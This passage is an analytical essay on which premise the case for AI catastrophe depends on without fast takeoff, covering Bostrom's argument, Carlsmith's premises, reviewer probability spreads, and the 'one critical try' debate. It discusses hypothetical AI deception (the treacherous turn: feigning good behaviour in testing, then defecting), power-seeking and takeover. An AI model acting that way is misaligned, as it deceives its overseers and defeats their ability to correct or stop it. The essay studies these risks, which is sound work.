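# Which premise the case for AI catastrophe depends on when fast takeoff is not assumed

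## What takeoff speed did in the original argument

The case for AI catastrophe is the argument that very capable AI could lead to human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out much of it in the 2000s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). The title is the usual term for AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Both men worried most about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

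Early versions of the argument also assumed that AI would go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, perhaps within days. Many writers have since dropped that assumption but still think the danger is high. If their estimate is justified, some other premise must now support it. To find that premise, we need to know what the assumption of speed contributed to the original argument.

### Speed, discontinuity and explosion

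People use "fast takeoff" to mean three different things. Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If a system does research about as well as a competent scientist in January, and its successor outperforms every research institution on Earth by December, the takeoff lasted less than a year. If the same change took thirty years, the takeoff would be slow, whether progress was steady or came in jumps.

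A discontinuity is a jump in ability well above the earlier trend. The clearest example in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* is nuclear weapons. A chain reaction does not occur at all until many separate breakthroughs are in place, so the fissile material would have been mostly useless to a bomb project without the implosion calculations. Firearms show that progress can be fast without a discontinuity. The earliest were worse than crossbows, the arquebus was better in some respects and worse in others, and muskets and rifles came later. Progress in guns sped up greatly during the Industrial Revolution but never jumped.

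An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. For example, a system might halve the time its developers need to build the next one, which then halves the time again. Older texts use "FOOM" for the extreme form of this loop. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) estimates that thousands of people now do research at the frontier, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more because software is easy to copy.

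*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a good case that an explosion need not involve a jump. AI will probably be able to speed up research a little, then somewhat, before it can speed it up enormously, so the feedback loop strengthens gradually. A discontinuity requires the further claim that self-improving systems stall after a few gains below some threshold and keep improving above it. The nuclear comparison assumes such a threshold without showing that AI has one. Fast progress doesn't require an explosion either. In the mathematical model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), higher baseline research productivity can accelerate progress without making it self-amplifying, and a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration.

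Even a true explosion can take several shapes. If the ability of the best AI, A, grows at a rate proportional to A, growth is exponential. If the rate is proportional to A raised to a power greater than one, A becomes infinite at a finite date, and the curve has a vertical asymptote. Some curves lie between these two. If the rate is proportional to A times the logarithm of A, for example, A eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that forecasters have neglected this middle class and that the vertical asymptote is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. This is because an asymptote requires the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes, to keep shrinking towards zero. If successive generations take twelve months, six, three and so on, infinitely many fit into two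 years. If no generation can take less than a month, because chips and training runs need time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and there is no asymptote.

### The five theses of 2013

Yudkowsky's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (MIRI, 2013) is the most compact statement of the early argument. Its intelligence explosion thesis is that a sufficiently smart AI can quickly make large gains in ability, such as by improving its own algorithms or buying or stealing server time. On this view, the AI can use those gains to make further gains, and it will reach very high levels of intelligence before it runs out of quick ways to improve.

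The other four theses concern goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any set of preferences, including a preference for as many paperclips as possible. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most goals give an agent reason to seek power, resources and self-preservation. An agent needs matter and energy, for example, whether it wants to make paperclips or fill a galaxy with happy beings. The complexity of value thesis holds that no short computer program could generate a description of human preferences, even an idealised one. The fragility of value thesis holds that leaving out a small part of human values makes the future nearly worthless. Yudkowsky compares this to dialling a telephone number with nine of its ten digits right, which does not reach someone ninety percent similar to the person you wanted.

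Yudkowsky drew two lemmas from these theses. The first is that developers should have an AI work out what people would want on reflection, rather than write a list of good things into it. Bostrom calls this method indirect normativity. The second is that building a safe system, then called a "Friendly AI", takes a large but finite amount of extra work. The resulting strategy was to start the foundational research early and make sure that a careful project has some advantage over careless ones.

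Only one of the five theses is about explosive growth, but the rest of the argument relies on it. The other four theses, which are about goals, can stand without it, and together they imply that a very powerful system with slightly wrong goals would be a disaster. They leave open whether anyone would build such a system without noticing the fault, whether it would face rivals of similar strength, and whether people could switch it off. The explosion thesis settled those questions. It also made safety look harder. Part of the extra work that MIRI described was keeping a goal system intact through "a billion sequential self-modifications", and Yudkowsky feared that an explosion might begin with crude systems, such as programs that rewrite themselves by genetic algorithms and preserve no stable goals. Without runaway self-modification, part of the difficulty disappears, and a later writer who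 argues that alignment is hard must find other reasons, for example in how developers now train AI systems.

Yudkowsky kept a premise about rapid growth when he shortened the list. In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he asked which of a few statements Caplan denied. These included orthogonality and instrumental convergence. They also included the possibility of rapid gains in capability or large differences in capability between systems, which Yudkowsky thought more plausible than not. This last premise can hold without rapid gains, because a large gap between AI and people can open slowly. Several later versions of the argument need only the gap.

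### Bostrom's argument

*Superintelligence* arranges similar material into a chain that begins with the transition to superintelligence. Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, every gain in its intelligence adds to that effort and skill, so growth accelerates unless further improvement gets harder at a similar pace. Bostrom considers a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days a serious possibility, and a slow one, lasting decades or centuries, unlikely.

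He inferred that a fast takeoff would give one actor or coalition a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control of the world. The inference depends on how long the leader's head start is relative to the takeoff. If takeoff lasts a week, a project six months ahead of its rivals gains that advantage, because its system is superintelligent while theirs are still below human level. If takeoff lasts ten years, the same six months gives it a modest lead over competitors with comparable machines.

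Bostrom brings in goals only at this point. The first superintelligence could have aims quite unlike human ones (the orthogonality thesis) and would have reasons to acquire resources without limit (the instrumental convergence thesis). Humans are made of useful matter and depend on more of it. Bostrom therefore concluded that humanity could quickly become extinct.

Bostrom argued that developers could not rely on testing to find out a system's goals. A system that is still weak, and understands that its developers would correct it or shut it down, has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Good behaviour during testing is therefore weak evidence about those goals. A system that had been pretending would start to act on its real goals once it was too strong for anyone to stop. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

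### The three steps that needed a jump

Tom Adamczewski, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) that the assumption of a discontinuity supported three separate steps in this chain.

One claim that fast takeoff supported was that a single system could gain a decisive strategic advantage. To take over the world, a system would have to be much more powerful than both people and every other AI. Without a sudden jump in capability, it is hard to see how it would get so far ahead of systems built a little earlier by similar methods.

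Fast takeoff also supported the claim that developers cannot solve alignment by trial and error. Engineers normally make things safe by watching them fail and repairing them. If AI abilities grow gradually, mildly misaligned systems do moderate damage first, and their developers learn from it. But if abilities jump, the first system capable of irreversible harm may also be the first to show signs of misalignment.

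Adamczewski's remaining step is the treacherous turn. It is hard for an AI to deceive its developers successfully. If abilities improved gradually, some systems would have a motive to deceive before they could do it well, and people would catch them trying. A sudden leap in ability would skip the stage in which systems deceive badly enough to be caught.

Fast takeoff supported three different steps in the argument, and a single replacement premise may not support them all. A premise about competition between companies, for example, could explain why developers ignore the small failures, but not how one system gets ahead of the others. Later writers have sometimes dropped a step instead of repairing it. A decisive strategic advantage requires a gap between the best AI and the next best, but a collective takeover by AI systems requires only a gap between AI and people, which can open at any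 takeoff speed.

The most useful objection to Adamczewski's analysis concerns trial and error. An early reader pointed out that noticing a fault doesn't mean developers can correct it. A weak system with slightly wrong goals may be hard to repair but still "aligned enough" to be worth using, so its developers sell it and carry on. The objection seems right, and it makes gradual progress less reassuring. But the failure it describes depends on repairs being hard and on developers being tempted to sell a flawed system, and both claims need their own evidence.

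The philosopher William MacAskill has said that the newer arguments share little with the old ones except the conclusion, but some writers doubt that the argument has changed so much. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replies that the old argument gave a sufficient condition for very rapid growth, namely AI above human level in every relevant respect, and that most people in the field still accept it but disagree about what happens before that point. This is a fair description of the forecasting dispute, but it does little to support Adamczewski's three steps, which all depend on what happens before that point. If very powerful systems exist for years before the explosive phase, developers can learn from them and rivals have time to catch up.

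### The restatements

A restatement is a later version of the risk argument that changes or drops a premise but keeps the conclusion. Four restatements matter most.

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a catastrophe without a sudden intelligence explosion in a single system. In this scenario, AI systems pursue measurable proxies for what people want and take over more and more decisions, until humanity can no longer steer its own future.

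In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument into premises about what AI systems people will build, what those systems will seek and whether anyone can stop them, and gave each premise a probability.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They strongly emphasized the gap between systems too weak to kill everyone and systems strong enough to do so, because how fast developers reach that gap does not obviously affect whether they get only one chance to cross it.

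"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit as AI replaces human participation in each. This could happen without any AI system trying to seize power.

Philosophers have begun to classify the alternatives. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two types of AI existential risk*, separates an abrupt, "decisive" route to catastrophe from an "accumulative" one, in which damage builds up gradually. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, treat the argument from power-seeking separately from the hypothesis of runaway growth. On their account, AI systems could gain power through extreme intelligence or through numbers, since software is easy to copy and many capable systems might cooperate. People might also hand power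 over, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. Neither of the last two routes needs a jump in ability, although the route through numbers assumes that the copies would cooperate.

Some versions of the argument still use the old premise. *The Problem*, MIRI's later statement of its case, includes the feedback loop in which AI gets better at improving itself. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, took a middle position in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, writing that he did not want his version of the argument to depend on a takeoff lasting less than a month.

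### How fast is fast?

Ngo's one-month threshold is one of many. Christiano once defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a "slow" takeoff like this would be the fastest economic change on record. Yudkowsky has said he expects ordinary growth of about five percent a year until, very suddenly, everybody dies.

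The disagreement became explicit in 2022, in the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel held that fast takeoff had been a core premise of the classic arguments. He could cite *Superintelligence*, which devotes two chapters to fast takeoff and the advantage it might give before discussing an AI's goals, and several early papers with "intelligence explosion" in their titles. A defender of the classic case first replied that he could not recall any text in which fast takeoff was a necessary component, then conceded that it does have "takeoff speeds between 1 week and 10 years" as a core premise.

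A week is too short to pass a law or train a replacement model, whereas in ten years governments change hands several times and companies release many generations of systems, each of which can fail in instructive ways. The defender saw little difference for the basic argument between a week and a year, though he allowed that a year gives more room for countermeasures. He also thought that the situation would look very different if AI spent five years or more in the human range, which is hard to reconcile with an upper limit of ten. His concession is too loose to establish much about what the classic case required, but it shows that a writer who claims not to assume fast takeoff may be assuming something that another writer would call fast.

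Removing speed from the argument is therefore a way to test whether the other premises still support the conclusion, not a forecast that takeoff will be slow. Nobody has ruled out a fast takeoff. Garfinkel thought the early arguments for one had serious gaps, but he added that he was not claiming a consensus against it.

### Whether AI research is accelerating itself

The evidence of 2026 makes that caution necessary because it bears on three questions that people often merge: whether AI is improving faster than before, whether AI's own contribution is causing the acceleration, and whether that contribution is strong enough to sustain it.

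AI systems are doing more of the research. GovAI cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its systems completed 26 percent of its internal research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. But this share is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research, because people may still do the parts that limit the pace. In July, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5, which reports safety tests, that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. The model also did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

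In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to measure the loop in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. In their models the outcome depends on a product of elasticities, each being the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one percent. To use invented figures, if making AI ten percent better raised research output by five percent, and the extra research made AI a further four percent better, each trip round the loop would return four tenths of the improvement that went in, and the effect would die away. If each trip returned more than went in, the acceleration would sustain itself. From a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loops are not yet strong enough for that, though they appear to be strengthening. They also allowed that AI might get better at the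 benchmarks of AI research without getting better at most economically valuable work.

In the same month, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others warned in a paper that the world is unprepared for a rapid intelligence explosion. Olson (2026) reported on the paper for the news site Axios in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. Pachocki's name matters because his company is trying to automate AI research, but the list of names is only evidence about expert opinion and adds no measurement of the self-improvement loop. Naam (2026) made the sceptical case in the same week in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

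Newer evidence points towards greater speed. In the autumn, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released the results of a study it conducted inside Anthropic. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by a writer who works at OpenAI, the main finding was that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In July it had judged that it did not meet that definition.

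Sceptics quoted in the essay noted that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version of METR's study, and that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. A laboratory that buys far more computing power should progress faster even without a feedback loop. The phrase "well-specified tasks" also leaves open the possibility, which Cunningham and colleagues raised, that progress could be narrow without being broad. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, conflated the speed of progress with its cause when he inferred that a doubled pace would mean Anthropic had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement.

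Other reports from the autumn are weaker or less exact. According to the newsletter post *2027* (2026), OpenAI has classed one of its newest models as "High" in AI self-improvement, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that his company was starting to get onto the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement. But Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* (2026), published in November, says that no AI has yet developed a successor on its own.

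Forecasters have nonetheless come to expect faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. He also reports that Christiano, the best-known proponent of gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. If Christiano is right, the step about trial and error regains some, but not all, of its support, because developers would have little time to learn from each failure. Progress at double the rate is still continuous, with weaker systems arriving before stronger ones, and METR's finding shows no sign of the jump that Bostrom's argument relied on.

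## How to tell which premise a conclusion depends on

To identify the premise that matters most when fast takeoff is not assumed, we need a definition of dependence that distinguishes between premises. Checking whether the conclusion fails without a premise doesn't do this. Suppose an argument has six premises, and catastrophe follows only if all six are true. The probability of catastrophe is then the product of the premises' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. Setting any of these probabilities to zero makes the product zero, so by this test the conclusion depends on every premise, even unremarkable ones such as the claim that companies will have reasons to build powerful AI. Smaller reductions don't distinguish between the premises either, since halving any one of the probabilities halves the product.

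Four measures distinguish the premises. A premise's leverage is how much the probability of catastrophe would rise if the premise were certain. Its share of disagreement is how much of the difference between people's overall estimates comes from their different estimates of that premise. A premise has independent support if the evidence for it would still hold if the other premises were false. A premise recurs if it appears in every restatement of the argument. Leverage can be calculated from one person's probabilities, and shares of disagreement from several people's. The other two measures require judgement.

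### Leverage in Carlsmith's argument

The best-known list of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith's six premises, all dated to 2070, are:

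1. Timelines: it will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars in total.
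5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will scale until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: this loss of power will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 5.1 percent. If a premise with probability p becomes certain, the result rises by a factor of 1/p.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Factor if certain | New result |
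|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 1.54 | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 1.25 | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 2.5 | 12.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 1.54 | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 2.5 | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 1.05 | 5.4% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment have the most leverage because Carlsmith doubted them most. This dependence on doubt is also the measure's weakness, since a premise that everyone accepts has almost no leverage, even if the argument would fail without it.

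None of the six premises mentions speed. Carlsmith wrote that some people consider a discontinuous takeoff essential to the argument but that he did not. He discussed takeoff in a chapter on whether people could correct AI systems that had begun to seek power, so speed affects his estimate mainly through the disempowerment premise. If a fast takeoff made disempowerment certain and changed nothing else, the estimate would rise from 5 to 13 percent. If it also made high-impact failures certain, because developers had no time to learn from smaller ones, the estimate would be 20 percent. Speed could also make alignment harder by removing the chance for trial and error, so its effect on the estimate could be large.

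In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Bates, whose essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* reuses the six premises, could find no published account of which probabilities had changed. The table shows that the result would stay below 10 percent if Carlsmith had become certain of only one of the premises on timelines, incentives, high-impact failures or catastrophe. He must therefore have become more pessimistic about alignment difficulty, disempowerment, or several premises at once.

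### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith, asked other people to review his report and give their own probabilities. The lowest overall estimate was 0.00002 percent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was more than 77 percent, from Soares. Soares wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that 5 percent was much too low.

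To find out which premises produced this spread, it helps to turn the product into a sum by taking logarithms. If P is a reviewer's result and p₁ to p₆ are the six probabilities, then

log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₆

and the share of disagreement that belongs to premise i is

Cov(log pᵢ, log P) / Var(log P).

The variance, Var, measures how widely the reviewers' results spread. The covariance, Cov, is large when reviewers who give the premise a low probability also tend to reach a low result. The six shares add up to one, although individual shares can be negative. Logarithms suit the problem because lowering a probability from 2 percent to 1 percent halves the product, just as lowering it from 80 percent to 40 percent does.

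Nine of the twelve reviewers with public estimates gave a number for every premise. Of the other three, Soares merged several premises, the philosopher David Wallace left the last premise blank, and an anonymous computer scientist gave no number for alignment difficulty. The shares below come from the nine complete sets.

| Premise | Range of estimates | Share, all nine | Share without Thorstad |
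|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25–90% | 1% | 20% |
| Incentives | 20–90% | 9% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1–80% | 48% | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 10–90% | 6% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5–95% | 36% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 50–98% | 0% | 11% |

Thorstad gave alignment difficulty a probability of one in a thousand and disempowerment one in two hundred, and with so few reviewers his answers dominate the calculation. Without him, the same two premises still come first, but their share of the disagreement falls from 84 percent to half, and the share due to timelines rises from almost nothing to a fifth. The ranking of the top two is therefore fairly stable, but the exact percentages depend on which reviewers are included, and the reviewers were not a random sample.

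A premise that draws a wide range of answers doesn't necessarily account for a large share of the disagreement about the conclusion. Among the eight reviewers other than Thorstad, the logarithms of the estimates varied most for high-impact failures, mainly because one anonymous engineer gave that premise 10 percent. But the engineer also gave alignment difficulty 80 percent and disempowerment 90 percent, and had an overall estimate of about 2 percent, near the middle of the group.

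A larger exercise points more clearly to disempowerment. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, which they put at 58 percent against his 40. But they gave lower probabilities to high-impact failures (25 percent), disempowerment (5 percent) and catastrophe (40 percent). On the logarithmic scale, disempowerment alone accounts for about 65 percent of the gap between the product of their numbers and the product of Carlsmith's. Alignment difficulty narrows the gap, so arguing that alignment is hard would not address why their overall estimate is lower than his.

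Bates found a similar pattern in a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The average probability they gave that failures would scale to the disempowerment of humanity was 57 percent across the full sample and 76 percent among the self-described experts. Multiplying each group's average answers gives an overall risk of 19 percent for the full sample and 30 percent for the experts. The disempowerment premise accounts for about 62 percent of that gap, measured in logarithms, so Bates overstated its role when he concluded that it drives almost all of the difference. He also said that we would learn more about the risk by asking about containment than about any other premise, although in his opening summary he named the difficulty of alignment as the best early sign of whether the risk is high.

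The individual reviewers disagree about alignment difficulty about as much as they do about disempowerment, but in both comparisons between groups, the disagreement is mostly about disempowerment. People who accept that alignment will be hard can still disagree by a factor of eight or more about whether anyone could contain the resulting failures.

### What the percentages hide

For the eight reviewers other than Thorstad, a premise's share of the disagreement is not the amount that would disappear if everyone agreed about that premise. If their answers to the six questions had been unrelated, the variance of their results would have been about half as large. The rest of the variance exists because reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about the others, perhaps because of a general outlook on technology or on human competence. The formula divides this part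 of the variance among the premises, but settling a single premise would leave any such outlook in place, where it would still influence the other five answers.

Correlation between premises also complicates leverage. The factor of 2.5 for alignment difficulty is right if we learn only that the premise is true, but real evidence usually bears on other premises as well. An experiment in which a safety method failed without anyone noticing would suggest that alignment is hard and that developers will miss failures after deployment, so it should raise our estimates for both premises.

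Correlation also matters for the 1.6 percent that Bates's essay gives as the best estimate of the risk. Bates took one respondent's answer for each premise at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The averages for the six premises multiply to 18.7 percent, but his figure is a geometric mean, which very low results pull down sharply. When the draws are independent, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the averages, so sampling alone does not lower it. Independent draws also combine one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containment, even though few people may hold both views. Bates is right that one low probability can make the whole product low, whatever the others are. That supports his claim that the risk could plausibly be very low, but it is not a reason to replace the average with 1.6 percent.

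Some reviewers thought the long chain of premises led to low answers. The "multiple-stage fallacy" is the mistake of dividing a claim into many stages and giving each a moderate probability, so that the product comes out small whatever the claim is. Garfinkel's six numbers multiply to 0.4 percent. In the discussion of *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"* he said this surprised him because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent, and he accepted that the chain might have biased him downwards. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's numbers multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. The superforecasters' median answers multiply to 0.2 percent, but their overall figure was 1 percent. In all three cases the product is lower than the overall judgement, so the numbers for single premises are not a reliable record of what people believe.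 The gap doesn't show which figure is right, because people also overrate vivid stories with many steps.

### Splitting and merging the premises

How a writer divides an argument into premises also affects which premise appears most important. Suppose Carlsmith had written alignment difficulty as two premises, each with a probability of 63 percent. Their product would still be 40 percent and his estimate would not change. But each new premise would have a leverage of 1.6 instead of 2.5, and disempowerment alone would have the highest leverage.

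People often propose dividing the argument differently. *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turned Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model, describes a workshop where several participants wanted to replace the question of alignment difficulty with two others, namely how likely developers are to build misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. Even if a careful company builds an aligned system at great expense, a careless rival might build a misaligned one, which the aligned system might then help to contain. The participants also found that a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural intermediate step for some scenarios, such as a quiet takeover through manipulation or one where people give a system more and more power by entirely legal means. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes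 a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment, which is not among Carlsmith's six premises.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity might survive. AI research might reach a technical plateau before it produces extremely powerful systems. Governments might ban further development, perhaps after an accident. Developers might align powerful systems. Or oversight might work, meaning that people could reliably detect misaligned systems and disable them. Catastrophe requires all four layers of protection to fail, so its probability is again a product, this time of each layer's chance of failing. That product is about 6 percent if each layer has a 50 percent chance of failing, and about 66 percent if each has a 90 percent chance.

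The two lists don't match line by line, but Carlsmith's premises fit roughly into the four layers. Timelines and incentives together correspond to the failure of the first two layers, with a probability of 52 percent. Alignment difficulty and high-impact failures correspond to a failure of alignment, at 26 percent, and disempowerment and catastrophe to a failure of oversight, at 38 percent. In this grouping, alignment has the greatest leverage, a factor of 3.8 against 2.6 for oversight. But if we merge Carlsmith's last three premises, as one commenter on the reviews did, the merged premise has a probability of 25 percent and a leverage of 4, compared with 2.5 for alignment difficulty. Which premise has the greatest leverage therefore depends on how the premises are grouped, even when the underlying probabilities stay the same.

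Cappelen and colleagues say their list is one useful way of dividing up possible futures, not the only correct one. They also allow for periods as long as thousands of years. Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 makes takeoff speed matter more, because a slow takeoff might not finish by then. Over thousands of years, even a takeoff lasting several decades ends with extremely powerful AI, and oversight would have to work for all the centuries that follow.

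The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that a list of survival stories can't be complete. If there are other ways to survive, multiplying the chances that the listed ones fail gives an upper bound on the risk. Dung's example was a world with many superhuman AI systems in which the aligned ones restrain the misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a possible fifth story but doubted that the overestimate was large. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The comparison is weaker than it looks because we know from experience why people miss parties but have no experience of surviving superintelligence. Carlsmith's list would tend to underestimate the total risk from AI, since it covers only one route to catastrophe.

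Nate Soares and the forecaster Eli Lifland made a related complaint, that Carlsmith's list of six premises that must all be true makes survival look like the default and catastrophe look like the result of a long run of bad luck. They thought it at least as natural to list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, which makes survival look unlikely. Both lists can be logically correct, but a forecaster assigning probabilities to the items may reach very different estimates of the overall risk depending on which list they use. Participants in the workshop recommended balancing the two rather than replacing one bias with another.

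### Reasons for believing a premise

Leverage and share of disagreement don't show why people accept a premise, and those reasons matter a great deal when fast takeoff is not assumed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave the disempowerment premise a probability of 20 percent. He expected correction to be relatively easy unless takeoff was very fast (a "FOOM") or AI systems sustained a coordinated deception for a long time. Without fast takeoff, only the second of these reasons for taking the premise seriously remains. Soares expected governments and companies to respond badly even to clear warnings, and he thought few systems would be strong enough to do great harm yet weak enough for people to correct. His reasons for accepting the premise could still hold if takeoff lasted years.

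To find out whether a premise has independent support, we can suppose that another premise is false and see what evidence remains. If alignment turned out to be easy, the record of how governments respond to disasters would still be evidence about how well they would handle dangerous AI. But the argument that people could not contain AI because every copy would share the same hidden goal would no longer hold, since there would be no hidden goal. Disempowerment therefore has independent support if Soares is right about institutions, and much less if Aschenbrenner is right.

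### When many arguments agree

The most direct test seems to be whether a premise recurs across arguments. If several writers reach the same conclusion from different assumptions, the conclusion probably needs any premise they all use, and probably doesn't need an assumption that only some of them use. This test requires comparing premises rather than whole scenarios. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports a 2020 survey that asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which scenarios of existential catastrophe they found most likely, and 75 replied. A survey like this can show which scenarios researchers find plausible, but not which premise supports them, because researchers who favour different scenarios may all be relying on the same one. Clarke and colleagues also warned that their scenarios might not be mutually exclusive, and that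 readers should treat the results only as signposts.

Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that biologists should study the same problem with several models, each containing different simplifications. A result that follows from all of them, which he called a robust theorem, probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. For example, he used three different models to derive the claim that species evolve broad niches in uncertain environments. Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about how much this kind of agreement can prove.

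Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that this works straightforwardly only if we know that at least one of the models is true. If all of them might be false, a shared result may reflect an assumption they share rather than a fact about nature. It is also unclear what makes two models independent. In 2006 Michael Weisberg defended a more modest version, in which biologists look for the common structure that produces the shared result, then check separately whether that structure exists in the world. Weisberg's version seems right here, because agreement among arguments can reveal a premise they need but is no evidence that the premise is true.

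Arguments about AI are far from independent of one another. When Bates searched two online forums for models that gave a probability to each step towards catastrophe, he found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. All eleven share one structure, so their agreement about which steps matter may come from that structure. Prose restatements vary more, but the people who wrote them have read and criticised one another for years. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano.

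Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems that seek power, but "Gradual Disempowerment" does not, so that premise does not recur in every restatement unless we restrict the conclusion to takeovers by AI. All the restatements do claim that people will fail to correct the problem in time. That claim recurs partly because it is so general that almost any story of permanent catastrophe must include it. Carlsmith's disempowerment premise is also general, though less so, because it comes one step before the conclusion and covers every doubt that the earlier premises leave out. If a large share of the disagreement is about that premise, we learn that people differ about whether correction will fail, but not what they think would make it fail.

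## Whether humanity gets only one chance when progress is gradual

If fast takeoff is not assumed, the premise that most directly takes its place is that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares derive this premise from the gap between systems too weak to kill everyone and systems strong enough to do so. Developers can test their methods only on the weaker systems, but the methods have to work on the stronger ones. The critical try is the first system past the gap, which could take lasting control if it were misaligned.

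The idea that humanity gets only one chance used to be a consequence of fast takeoff. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, wrote that a "hard" (fast) takeoff mattered mainly because it made getting an AI's values right on the first try much more important. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky wrote of the "first critical try" and added that he considered none of the difficulties impossible to overcome, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. On his account, then, much of the danger comes from the lack of retries. In September 2025 several writers publicly debated whether humanity would still lack retries if progress were gradual.

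### The exchange of September 2025

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for *Asterisk*, Collier argued that its case for near-certain extinction relies on a fast takeoff that Yudkowsky and Soares barely mention. Collier also worries about superintelligent AI, but she thought the claim that humanity gets "one shot at the real test" tacitly assumes that today's systems are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them can't teach us anything. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she expected people to have "more than one shot". She pointed out that recent progress has followed predictable trends. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there. Collier called the book's assumption fast takeoff, but since her argument allows for fast progress, the assumption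 is really that progress will be discontinuous.

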